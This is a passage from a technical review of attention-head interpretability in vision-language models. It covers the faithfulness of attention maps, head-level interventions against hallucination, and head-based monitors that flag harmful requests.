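A simple way to test whether the answer depends on the attended region is to hide that region and see whether the answer changes. Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. They infer that attention is causally necessary, but they report no control that masks a random 30% of patches. Hiding almost a third of a picture is likely to reduce accuracy somewhat, whichever patches are chosen.

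*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) shows how much such a control matters. Its VLM includes a visual grounder, a component trained to find the image regions needed for each step of reasoning. On V* Bench, a test of visual detail, the model's accuracy was 83.8% with the full images. It fell by 6.1 points, to 77.7%, when random regions were hidden, and by 47.3 points, to 36.5%, when the same number of regions chosen by the grounder's attention were hidden. The grounder's attention therefore identifies regions that the answers depend on. But the grounder was trained to look for evidence, so this result doesn't establish that attention is a faithful guide in the ordinary heads of a standard VLM.

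For standard VLMs, *AnswerMap* (2026) compares several kinds of maps on two tests, using Qwen3-VL-4B as its main model. In the agreement test, the model points at the object named in a phrase, and the researchers check whether the map is high at that point. The score is an AUC, the probability that the map is higher at the model's point than at a random cell. It is calculated like the AUROC above, but over places instead of answers. In the deletion test, the researchers cover the map's eight highest cells out of 64 with grey and count how many previously correct answers change.

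The paper's own method, also called AnswerMap, cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip by itself, and asks whether the object is in it. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column. Among the alternatives, occlusion hides one cell at a time and measures the effect on the answer. Attention rollout multiplies the attention of successive layers to trace tokens back to the input. The method in the third row of the table weights attention by gradients, which indicate how strongly the answer responds to each attention weight.

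| Map | Agreement (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 | 0.824 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.656 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, one layer | 0.380 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

TextVQA contains questions about text in images, and GQA contains questions about objects and their relationships. Combining a 3 × 3 grid with a 5 × 5 grid raises AnswerMap's agreement to 0.853, which gives the headline comparison of 0.85 against 0.38.

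That comparison makes attention look somewhat worse than it is. The 0.380 is for layer 15, which the researchers chose as the best of all 36 layers. The last layer scores higher, at 0.464, so they must have used another criterion, probably the correlation between the map's centre and the model's point, on which layer 15 is clearly better. In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the best layer's attention scores 0.634 and beats the other alternatives. On TextVQA, hiding the attended cells changed more than twice as many answers as hiding random ones, so the maps are of some use there, though still poor guides, while on GQA they were no better than chance.

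The deletion results also need care, because a changed answer doesn't always show that the original answer depended on the covered region. *AnswerMap* identifies the questions for which the model gave the same answer when the whole image was hidden. Covering the eight highest AnswerMap cells changed 22.0% of these answers, while covering random cells changed 2.4%. Presumably the model guesses the same word when the whole image is hidden, but reads another word or gives no answer when only the crucial writing is covered.

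A wrong answer can depend on a region as much as a correct one. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered yes 4,006 times, including 223 times when the object was absent. Covering the cells with the highest AnswerMap values changed 41.0% of the correct yes answers and 69.5% of the false ones, while covering random cells changed 1.4% and 11.2%. Many of the false yes answers apparently depended on a particular part of the image, perhaps something that resembled the missing object. Someone who treated dependence on a region as a sign of correctness would have trusted the wrong answers more than the correct ones.

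Some answers may also not depend on any single region. Song and colleagues' *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (2026) found, according to *AnswerMap*, that the faithfulness of attention varies from one input to the next, and that often no attended region is necessary by itself. If a picture of a bus shows the route number on the front and on the side, the model can read either, so hiding one does not change the answer even if the heads read it. As with redundancy between heads, the remedy is to hide both numbers. An average over many questions would mix such cases with ones where attention is an excellent guide.

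Another limitation of deletion is that it hides pixels, whereas heads attend to tokens. *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and found that the image tokens with the greatest effect on the answer often lie outside the target region. Because the encoder mixes information across the image, a head may get information about a dog from tokens that the attention map places on the carpet beside it, so hiding the carpet would test the wrong pixels.

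### An audit of chest X-ray models

These questions are pressing in medicine because a heatmap over an X-ray can reassure a doctor who has no other way to check the model. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) audited the medical VLM MedGemma-4B and two fine-tuned versions of it, as well as the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B and the X-ray specialist CheXagent. It tested whether attention falls inside boxes that radiologists drew, whether it falls inside their more precise outlines, and whether it matches the patches that change the answer when hidden. Every VLM failed at least one of these three kinds of tests.

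In the first test, on 637 X-rays, the base version of MedGemma placed 3.7% of its strongest attention in the box marking where radiologists saw the finding. It placed more in shifted boxes (4.2%) and in boxes placed elsewhere at random (5.2%). The attention therefore did not favour the correct location.

The results for the outlines are less clear. No VLM heatmap had more than 22% of its total weight inside the outline, but Sadanandan and Behzadan's positive control, an image classifier trained on X-rays, had only 21%. The brightest point of the classifier's map was inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 percentage points more often than for shuffled maps. For a fine-tuned MedGemma, attention multiplied by its gradient reached 39.7%, which was 17.1 points more than for shuffled maps. The control shows that better-than-chance localization is possible on these X-rays, but it doesn't beat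 the best VLM maps on this measure.

For the third test, they hid each of the 256 patches in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then correlated the drop with the attention on each patch. The table shows the results for two collections of X-rays.

| Version of MedGemma | PadChest | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.098 | +0.061 |
| Fine-tuned in layers 15–19 | −0.050 | +0.061 |
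| Fine-tuned in all layers | −0.168 | +0.053 |

The correlations are all small, and their sign changes with the collection. For Qwen3-VL-8B on PadChest, the correlation was −0.117. Attention gives almost no information about which patches matter, so a negative value does not mean that the model attends to the patches that matter least.

On PadChest, LLaVA-RAD's attention had a correlation of 0.137 with the effect of hiding image patches, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Hiding patches therefore had hardly any effect, so the correlation is little evidence that the heatmap is faithful. A heatmap is faithful only if the model uses the image and attends to the parts it uses. If the audit had checked only the correlation, LLaVA-RAD would have looked like its most faithful model.

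The effects measured in the occlusion test may also be mostly noise, because a finding such as an enlarged heart covers many patches, and hiding one leaves plenty of evidence. Noise pulls any correlation toward zero, even if attention is a good guide. The paper does not report a correlation for the classifiers, which could have shown how high it gets for a map known to be informative. In a separate test, Sadanandan and Behzadan restored patches in order of their importance on the map. The classifier's map beat a random order by only 0.024, and the differences for the VLMs were no larger, so this test had little power to tell good maps from bad ones.

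CheXagent illustrates that a poor heatmap and a poorly grounded decision are separate problems. It doesn't expose the attention weights needed for a heatmap, so Sadanandan and Behzadan could only compare the effect of hiding the radiologist's box with that of hiding a random area of the same size. The model relied on the marked region in VinDr-CXR, where the difference was 0.568, but showed no clear reliance on it in PadChest, where the difference was 0.038 and indistinguishable from zero.

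### When either the text or the image is enough

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, object to deletion tests in general because a VLM can answer some questions from the words alone. If hiding the right object doesn't change the answer, the test marks the map as unfaithful, even if the map correctly shows what the model read. They ranked nine explanation methods by hiding parts of the image, then again by hiding parts of the text, and the two rankings were practically unrelated (rank correlation of −0.06).

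They propose a score for how much the image and the text contribute jointly. Let f be the model's confidence in its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. After removing the most highlighted part of the image, of the text, or of both, one calculates

$$\text{synergy} = f_{\text{both removed}} - f_{\text{image removed}} - f_{\text{text removed}} + f_{\text{nothing removed}}$$

They average this over different amounts of removal and combine it with a matching score for adding parts to an empty input. Three idealised questions show what the formula rewards when the highlighted parts are exactly the right ones:

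| The model needs | Nothing removed | Image removed | Text removed | Both removed | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both image and text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

When the model needs both the image and the words, a perfect map gets the highest possible score. But when either is enough, a perfect map gets −1, while a map that highlights irrelevant parts leaves all four values at 1 and gets 0. The score is therefore a fair comparison only when the model needs both. Ky and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing three datasets designed to contain few questions that can be answered from the image or the words alone.

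Ky and colleagues found more support for attention than the other studies did. Across three VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters, rollout scored 0.101 and AttnLRP, which traces the answer's score backward through the attention layers, scored 0.102, compared with 0.073 for random maps. Two methods designed for VLMs, LLaVA-CAM and the token activation map, both scored 0.081. They suggest that these two methods behave too much like object detectors and highlight whatever stands out.

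The differences are small compared with the variation between individual questions, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 0.10 to 0.14. The ranking is also the reverse of the one in AnswerMap's deletion test on TextVQA, where hiding the cells picked by the token activation map changed 33.2% of answers and hiding those picked by rollout changed 9.5%, hardly more than the random control. The two tests use different models and questions, and they remove different things. The synergy score removes words as well as patches, so a method can gain from picking the right words even if its map of the image is mediocre. The study is good evidence that attention contains information about how image and text combine, but it doesn't establish that an attention map shows a person which part of the picture an answer came from.

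### What averaging hides

Most of the negative results concern attention averaged over many heads. Mann and colleagues averaged all the heads of a layer, AnswerMap uses the map of a whole layer, and Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged the heads of layers 10 to 20. An average can be useless even if some of the heads in it are excellent. Suppose two of a layer's 32 heads each give 0.6 of their attention to the relevant object, while each of the other 30 gives 0.3 to an attention sink in the corner and 0.01 to the object. In the average map, the sink has a value of 0.28 and the object 0.05, so the sink is six times as bright.

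Mann and colleagues' three models include LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which three localization heads found the named object about as well as a fine-tuned system did. The model's averaged attention does not predict whether its answer is correct, even though a few of its heads reliably locate the object. These findings are compatible, but they don't show whether the localization heads miss the object more often when the answer is wrong.

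It also matters at which tokens attention is read. Sadanandan and Behzadan read it at the last token of the prompt, and Mann and colleagues read it at the tokens of the answer. Kadir and Sonntag tested at which tokens selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B need to attend to the image, using 400 multiple-choice questions and 20 sets of random heads from the same layers as a control. For heads selected by their attention at the question's tokens, blocking attention to the image at the question and the answer options had the full effect, while blocking it at the last token alone had almost none. If other VLMs work the same way, an attention map taken at the last token shows attention after the image has already had most of its effect.

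Only two checks in these studies involve selected heads. Mann and colleagues ranked heads by how much their outputs directly raise or lower the scores of the possible answers, kept the top ones, and tried to predict from the shape of their attention whether the model's answer was correct. The best R² (the share of the variation in correctness that the prediction accounts for) was 0.008 in LLaVA, 0.080 in PaliGemma and 0.007 in Qwen2-VL.

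If half the answers are right and the scores are normally distributed, an R² of 0.08 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66, and an R² of 0.008 corresponds to 0.55. PaliGemma's selected heads may therefore contain a modest signal, although 0.080 is the best of several attempts and is probably somewhat inflated.

The check also selected heads for pushing the model toward an answer, which was the wrong property. Such a head may attend very little to the image, as L26 H26 did in the counting study, so the shape of its attention over the image is unlikely to be informative. The features again measured how sharp the attention was, not whether it was on the right object.

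AnswerMap's appendix reports the other check, which tests a version of the localization-heads method that selects heads afresh for each image. This version did no better than chance on either test. But it leaves out the step that makes the method work, which is to keep only the heads that recur across many images, so the result is weak evidence about the published heads.

There is also some evidence that individual heads carry a signal that an average over all heads would obscure. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, observed that when a model describes things that aren't in the picture, heads that fail to pick up visual cues are disproportionately active. This imbalance has not yet been shown to predict whether answers to new questions are correct.

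### A direct test of selected heads

To test whether selected heads predict correctness, one would choose and fix a set of heads, such as the visual retrieval heads or the gaze heads, using one group of images. The model would then answer new questions for which annotators had marked the relevant region. Each answer's score would be the share of the heads' attention that falls on that region, measured at the question tokens. One would calculate the score's AUROC separately for each type of question and compare it with the AUROCs for random heads from the same layers and for the model's own confidence. With 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, a score unrelated to correctness would have an AUROC within about 0.036 of 0.5 in 95% of experiments, so an AUROC of 0.55 would be detectable.

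To test for dependence, a researcher could use pairs of photographs that differ only in the attended region, such as a dog with a red collar and the same dog with a blue one. The model answers "red" to the first. The researcher then reruns the model on the first photograph but gives the selected heads the keys and values from the second. If the answer becomes "blue", it depended on what those heads read. If it stays "red", the researcher repeats the patch with all the heads. If the answer then becomes "blue", the information can reach it through other heads. If it is still "red", the model probably didn't get the answer from the collar.

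Replacing the keys and values of the whole image, not just the collar, would account for the encoder spreading information to neighbouring tokens. Applying the same patch to random heads would show whether the effect is specific to the selected heads. Unlike deletion, this procedure never shows the model a grey square, and it tests each answer separately. If the answers that changed to "blue" were the ones for which the heads had attended most to the collar, the attention map would be a fair guide to which answers these heads explain.

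## Using selected heads to correct or steer outputs

Researchers also change selected heads while a model runs to improve its answers. Most of this work aims to reduce hallucination, in which a VLM describes things that aren't in the picture. He, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe a typical case in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*. A VLM correctly described a vase of roses on a dining table, then added a cup and a bowl that weren't there. When the researchers removed the picture and let the model continue from the correct part of its description, it again added a cup and a bowl. The invented objects apparently came from language patterns, so one might strengthen the heads that respond to the image or weaken those that respond mainly to the text.

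The usual test, CHAIR, compares the objects named in descriptions of COCO photographs with the photographs' labels. CHAIR<sub>S</sub> is the percentage of descriptions that name at least one absent object, and CHAIR<sub>I</sub> is the percentage of named objects that are absent. If four descriptions name 20 objects in total, and the only absent ones are two in a single description, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> is 25 and CHAIR<sub>I</sub> is 10. A model can lower CHAIR<sub>S</sub> by naming fewer objects, so the score needs to be read together with the length or coverage of the descriptions.

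### Strengthening some heads and weakening others

To find heads that respond to the image, He and colleagues run the model with and without the picture and measure how far each head's output moves:

$$\text{VHD}_h = \lVert\, o_h(\text{image and text}) - o_h(\text{text only}) \,\rVert$$

They call this distance Vision-aware Head Divergence and compute it for each picture at the first token of the answer. They exclude heads that have both an unusually high score and an unusually strong output when the picture is missing. In each chosen layer, they then double the outputs of the highest-scoring half of the heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they do this in the second layer and the last 14, which affects about 240 of the 1,024 heads.

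Doubling a head's output turns the layer's result toward that head's contribution. If the running state is (4, 3) and the head contributed (0, 3), doubling gives (4, 6), and the angle from the first axis grows from 37 to 56 degrees. He et al. prove that this happens in general. Their proof applies to any head, useful or not, so the case for the heads they selected rests on their experimental results. The "fixed set" column gives the results when they chose the heads on one picture and used them for all the others.

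| Model | CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, unchanged | CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, heads chosen per picture | CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, fixed set | POPE F1, unchanged | POPE F1, heads chosen per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 45.3 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.7 | 33.3 | 44.7 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 29.1 | 25.0 | 37.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |

LLaVA-1.5's descriptions stayed about the same length (81 words instead of 83), so it didn't improve by writing less. As expected, halving the same heads' outputs raised CHAIR<sub>S</sub> to 55.8, although multiplying them by four disrupted the model. But the fixed set gave less than a third of the gain in LLaVA-1.5 and made LLaVA-NeXT worse than it was without intervention. One picture is a poor basis for choosing heads, and an average over several hundred might do better. Still, these results don't support the idea that a permanent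 group of "vision-aware heads" produces the improvement.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) weaken heads instead, in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (ICLR). They set each head of LLaVA-1.5-7B to zero in turn and measured how much the probability of words for absent objects fell, then subtracted the fall for words that named real objects. They call the heads with the highest scores hallucination heads. Together, these gave 4.75 times as much attention to the text as to the image. Whenever one of the top 20 gives more than 40% of its attention to the text, the method sets that part of its attention to zero. This lowered CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 51.8 to 29.6, but only to 41.8 when they selected heads without subtracting the effect on real objects.

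In a second, better-controlled experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned parts of the same model to rely less on text. Tuning 30 hallucination heads lowered CHAIR<sub>S</sub> to 35.0, while tuning 30 random heads gave 54.4 and tuning all parameters gave 56.3, both slightly worse than no tuning. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. But raising these heads' attention to the image had no effect, so the experiment doesn't show that they cause hallucination by neglecting the image. In addition, some heads that favour text, such as L31 H4, contribute nothing to hallucination.

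Cutting the text attention had modest side effects. When three people rated 500 descriptions per method from 1 to 5, it raised the score for avoiding hallucination from 3.25 to 3.87 and lowered the score for writing quality from 3.99 to 3.85. The total score on MM-Vet, a test of varied abilities, rose from 31.4 to 34.3.

In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) strengthen some heads while weakening others, using yes-or-no questions from GQA. To choose the heads, they replace one head's output at a time with the average output of the other heads in its layer. Positive heads are those whose replacement most lowers the probability of the right answer on questions the model got right, and negative heads are those whose replacement most raises it on questions the model got wrong. They then multiply the outputs of positive heads by up to 2 and those of negative heads by as little as 0, depending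 on the size of each head's effect. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.5% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 87.0% to 91.7% in InstructBLIP-7B. Removing ten random heads changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

Wang and colleagues selected and tested the heads on the same questions, but this overlap seems to have mattered little. When they selected heads using only a random 20% of the questions, the gain on the full set was nearly as large.

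Simply removing the ten most negative heads produced about four-fifths of LLaVA's gain. Three of these, head 11 in each of the last three layers, were negative for questions about attributes, objects and relations alike. Wang and colleagues found that negative heads often attend to distracting background. A simpler explanation is that some of these late heads push the model toward "yes" or "no" whatever the picture shows. If most mistakes were wrong "no" answers, removing a head that favours "no" would raise accuracy without improving how the model uses the picture.

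The results on POPE partly fit this explanation. With the heads found on GQA, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about common objects rose from 85.8% to 86.6%, and the share of present objects that it correctly reported rose from 76.7% to 79.8%. Half the questions should get a "yes", so the share of absent objects that it wrongly reported as present must have risen too, from about 5.1% to 6.6%. Part of the gain therefore came from answering "yes" more often. Comparing the edited model with an unedited one with a lower threshold for "yes" would show how much of the improvement remains.

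### Contrasting normal output with output from masked heads

Contrastive decoding leaves the normal run intact and compares it with a deliberately damaged one. Deng and Yang (2025), in *MaskCD*, do the damage by masking Image Heads. They let LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and select every head that gives more than 90% of its attention to the image at least once. Since the descriptions contain about 64,000 tokens, this is a loose criterion, and 238 heads (23%) meet it. For each new token, the model then runs once normally and once with the outputs of these heads set to zero. The final score is

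$$s = (1+\alpha)\, s_{\text{normal}} - \alpha\, s_{\text{masked}}$$

where α sets the strength of the contrast. With α = 1, the setting that worked best, an imaginary choice between two words could look like this:

| Next word | Normal score | Score with Image Heads masked | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| frisbee | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The normal run slightly favours "frisbee", but "frisbee" scores almost as well without the Image Heads, so the model probably isn't getting it from the picture. The subtraction makes "dog" win. As a control, Deng and Yang masked equally many random heads from the rest of the model. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are:

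| Measure | Normal output | Contrast with Image Heads masked | Contrast with random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR<sub>S</sub> (lower is better) | 50.2 | 40.6 | 44.0 |
| CHAIR<sub>I</sub> (lower is better) | 15.4 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| POPE accuracy | 80.9 | 84.9 | 83.6 |
| POPE precision (yes answers that are right) | 87.6 | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| POPE recall (present objects recognised) | 72.1 | 88.2 | 75.5 |
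| MME counting score | 101.7 | 168.3 | 133.3 |

Random heads gave about two-thirds of the selected heads' gain in CHAIR<sub>S</sub> and POPE accuracy, but only a quarter of the gain in CHAIR<sub>I</sub>. Much of the benefit may therefore come from subtracting a damaged model's output, regardless of which heads are missing.

The precision and recall figures make the POPE result look worse. They imply that the share of absent objects LLaVA reported as present rose from about 10% to 18% when the contrast used Image Heads, and fell to about 8% when it used random heads. A false "yes" is the hallucination POPE is meant to detect, so the method increased hallucination on this test even as accuracy improved. On the hardest questions, which ask about absent objects that often appear with those in the picture, false yeses rose from about 15% to 28%. The effect reversed in Qwen-VL-7B, where false yeses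 on the same questions fell from about 22% to 12%.

Another side effect of MaskCD is that Qwen-VL probably names far fewer objects in its descriptions. CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell from 50.8 to 12.4, while CHAIR<sub>I</sub> halved from 17.4 to 8.6. M3ID, a rival method, reached almost the same CHAIR<sub>I</sub> (8.8) but a much higher CHAIR<sub>S</sub> (39.8), and naming fewer objects under MaskCD would explain the difference. The published precision and F1 scores support this explanation, since they imply that the share of real objects mentioned fell from about 58% to 50%.

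The number of masked heads matters as well. With a threshold of 50% instead of 90%, the method masked almost half of LLaVA's heads, and CHAIR<sub>S</sub> rose to 54.8, worse than normal decoding. The contrast also requires a second run of the model for every token.

### Steering which concepts a description mentions

An edit can also aim to change what a description mentions rather than make it more accurate. Basile and colleagues edited the heads that their word-based decomposition ranked highest for a concept. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, they reversed the sign of 16 heads' outputs, about 1.6% of the model's heads, and almost eliminated colour words from captions of Flickr30k photographs. "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". The same procedure worked for words about feelings and quantities. The captions kept more than 80% of their original score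 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people.

Multiplying the outputs of 32 such heads by five increased the number of concept words by more than 60%. For the dachshund, a version with 16 heads produced "A black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater", which added two colours but no longer named the breed. The main measure counts colour words without checking whether the colours are right, so the method is better established as a way to control vocabulary than to improve descriptions.

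In image classification experiments, reversing the 32 heads selected for a set of images severely reduced accuracy on that set, while reversing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. But reversing heads selected for handwritten digits also impaired the recognition of house numbers and traffic signs. Basile and colleagues attribute this to the numerals that all three contain. Suppressing heads to remove a "handwritten digit" function would therefore also weaken the model's ability to read speed limits.

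### What a gain proves

An intervention can improve answers even if the label on the heads is wrong. Strengthening supposed object-finding heads might help because it lets more of the whole image through, or because it makes the model more willing to answer yes. Several comparisons can separate these explanations:

| Comparison | Result if the label is right |
|---|---|
| The same change to random heads from the same layers | Little or no gain |
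| The same change to all heads in those layers | A smaller gain, or harm |
| A change to other heads that alters the layer's output equally strongly | Little or no gain |
| Tasks that should not need the labelled function | No change |

When comparing selected heads with random ones, it is easy to overlook whether the interventions are equally strong. Doubling a head whose output has length 5 changes the residual stream by 5, while doubling one of length 0.5 changes it by 0.5. Vision-aware Head Divergence favours heads with large outputs, because a small output can't change much when the image is removed. Doubling an equal number of random heads would therefore probably be a weaker intervention, and a smaller gain from it would prove little. A fair comparison would increase the random heads' outputs until they changed the layer's output by the same amount as doubling the selected heads.

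The choice of unrelated task for testing an intervention depends on how the heads are labelled. If the heads only locate objects, strengthening them should not affect arithmetic in a text question. If they bring in all kinds of visual information, strengthening them should also improve answers to questions about colour and printed text. General benchmarks such as MM-Vet can reveal broad damage, but a small rise in the total score doesn't distinguish between these descriptions.

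### When more attention to the image does harm

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, later published at a 2026 workshop, changed the attention of all heads in chosen layers, so their experiments test the broad idea that a model would do better if it attended more to the image. They asked three VLMs to count up to 50 simple objects on patterned backgrounds. To double image attention, they multiplied the weights on image tokens by two and rescaled all the weights to sum to 1, so a head that had given the image 0.4 of its attention would give it 0.57. In some conditions, they used masks from a separate segmentation model to double attention to the objects and halve attention to the background. The table gives the percentage of exact counts from the paper's supplement.

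| Change to attention | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Kimi-VL-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 19 | 32 |
| Image doubled in all layers | 7 | 19 | 16 |
| Image halved in all layers | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Image doubled early, halved late | 37 | 20 | 20 |
| Image halved early, doubled late | 37 | 19 | 26 |
| Objects doubled, background halved, late layers | 35 | 19 | 30 |
| Objects doubled, background halved, middle layers | 10 | 18 | 24 |
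| Almost all attention forced onto the image | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Doubling image attention everywhere ruined counting in Qwen3-VL-8B but made no difference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an earlier model from the same developer. The two changes that helped Qwen3-VL most were opposites, so it is hard to argue that either corrected a known fault. They were also the best of 18 attempts on the same pictures, so part of the four-point gain may be luck. None of the changes improved Kimi-VL's accuracy.

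Halving image attention in Kimi-VL reduced the average relative error from 0.14 to 0.09 but also reduced exact counts from 32% to 20%. The model's guesses came closer on average while fewer were right, so a study that reported only one of these measures could have called the change either a success or a failure. (The supplement's discussion sometimes calls accuracy figures error figures, and the table above follows its result tables.)

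This correction would not be very practical even with perfect object masks, because a program that has already outlined every object could often count the outlines. Sengupta and colleagues present their work as a diagnosis of how VLMs count, and report similar trends on a sample of real photographs. The lesson for work on selected heads is that more attention to the image is not an improvement in itself, and that a change that is harmless in one model needs to be tested again in another.

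### Other tasks, pictures, languages and models

A yes-or-no answer is usually a single token, so a small shift toward "yes" or "no" can change the score considerably. In a description, the model can introduce an absent object at every step, and each mistake becomes part of the text that it continues. In Deng and Yang's results on AMBER, which tests both kinds of output, MaskCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 65.7% to 77.8%, but the share of descriptions with a hallucination also rose, from 29.2% to 34.5%. The rate of absent objects among those named fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.7%, but the descriptions covered more of the objects in the pictures, so more descriptions contained at least one mistake.

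Changes that improve a model's descriptions may not improve its answers to yes-or-no questions. Doubling image-sensitive heads greatly improved LLaVA-1.5's descriptions but hardly changed its POPE score.

Some evidence suggests that the correction also works on unfamiliar objects, though the size of its effect is hard to predict. Yang and colleagues selected their heads on COCO photographs and then tested them on NoCaps photographs of objects that COCO doesn't include. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell from 43.2 to 35.6, a reduction of 18%, compared with 43% on COCO. In MiniGPT-4, the reduction was slightly larger on NoCaps than on COCO. Deng and Yang found largely the same Image Heads whether they used photographs, paintings, AI-generated pictures or charts. This shows that the selection is stable, but whether masking those heads reduces hallucination on charts would still have to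 be measured.

Hallucination heads selected in one language may not work in another. Their attention patterns within the text resemble those of the language model from which LLaVA was built, with a similarity of 0.84 for the top-ranked head and 0.63 for the lowest-ranked head. If these heads encode associations such as that between dining tables and cups, different heads could encode them in Chinese or French. The language heads in Qwen3-VL-8B change the language of an answer without changing its content, which gives some hope that visual functions are shared across languages. A researcher could test this by translating the prompts, applying the published set of heads, and comparing the result with that of a set selected in the new language.

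Newer models may also have less to gain. The largest improvements come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. Yang and colleagues applied their method to several larger or later models:

| Model | CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, unchanged | CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, text attention cut |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8 | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 28.4 | 22.6 |
| Chameleon-30B | 38.0 | 34.8 |
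| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 23.2 | 20.4 |

The number of heads with a strong influence on hallucination also fell, from 42 in the 7B LLaVA to 37 in the 13B and 10 in the 34B. The 34B model differs from the others in language model and image resolution as well as size, so the cause of the decline is unclear. A method that nearly halves hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B might therefore reduce it only slightly in a current model, even if the heads it selects in that model have the same function.

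## Using heads to monitor a model or support a safety audit

A monitor raises an alarm when a request or an answer looks bad, without changing the model's answer. To build one, a developer ranks the heads on labelled examples, then trains a small classifier on the activity of the best ones to score each new case. The developer uses fresh examples to set the score threshold for an alarm, and another separate set to count misses and false alarms. After any change to the model, the developer needs to recheck at least the threshold and the counts.

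A threshold set just above the scores of 95% of the good examples is meant to limit false alarms to 5% of good cases. With only 200 good examples, ten score above the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be 3% or 8%.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are bad, and that a monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. For 10,000 outputs, the counts are:

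| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 1% of the good outputs. On a benchmark where half the cases are bad, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, so benchmark results can make a monitor look much more useful than it would be in practice.

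How much this matters depends on what the monitor looks for. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six VLMs describe 5,000 photographs, and 15% to 26% of the described objects they checked were not in the picture. If 20% of objects were absent, 83% of the alarms from the monitor in the example would be correct. Harmful requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so a safety monitor needs a far lower false-alarm rate than a hallucination monitor.

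### Heads that separate harmful from harmless requests

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a linear probe on each head's output at the last token of the prompt to flag harmful requests before the model wrote anything. They used the 5,040 harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench, which usually have innocent text and put the harmful content in the image, and added harmless examples from another source. When they trained the probes on 10% of the data, more than half of the heads exceeded 80% accuracy.

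To narrow the selection, Zheng and colleagues retrained the probes on as few as one or two pairs of examples, repeated this 20 times, and kept the heads that still did well, which they call safety heads. A probe can succeed with so few examples only if the difference between harmful and harmless requests is large in that head's output. They then joined the safety heads' outputs into one vector and trained a logistic regression on it to detect harmful requests. When the detector flags a request, the system adds a warning to the prompt before the model answers.

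The table shows the percentage of MM-SafetyBench requests that two models did not refuse. AdaShield is an earlier defence that adds a warning to every prompt.

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmful | LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmless | Qwen-VL-Chat, harmful | Qwen-VL-Chat, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 94.9 | 91.9 | 97.1 |
| AdaShield | 14.8 | 66.9 | 3.9 | 36.7 |
| Safety heads | 3.6 | 90.0 | 3.5 | 96.5 |

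The detector is clearly better than AdaShield, which made Qwen-VL-Chat refuse most harmless requests. But if 1% of requests were harmful, only about 9% of the requests LLaVA refused would be harmful. LLaVA would make about half of the mistaken refusals even without the detector.

MM-SafetyBench is an easy test for the safety heads. A classifier that used only the activations of LLaVA's vision encoder reached 94.0%, compared with 95.4% for the safety heads, so the heads in the language model added very little. The detector may also have learned some irrelevant difference between the harmful pictures and the harmless ones, which came from a different source. VLGuard gives better evidence because the harmful part can be in the picture or the text. The vision-encoder classifier scored exactly 50% on it, as one would expect if the same pictures came with both harmful and harmless questions, while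 the safety heads scored 98.4%.

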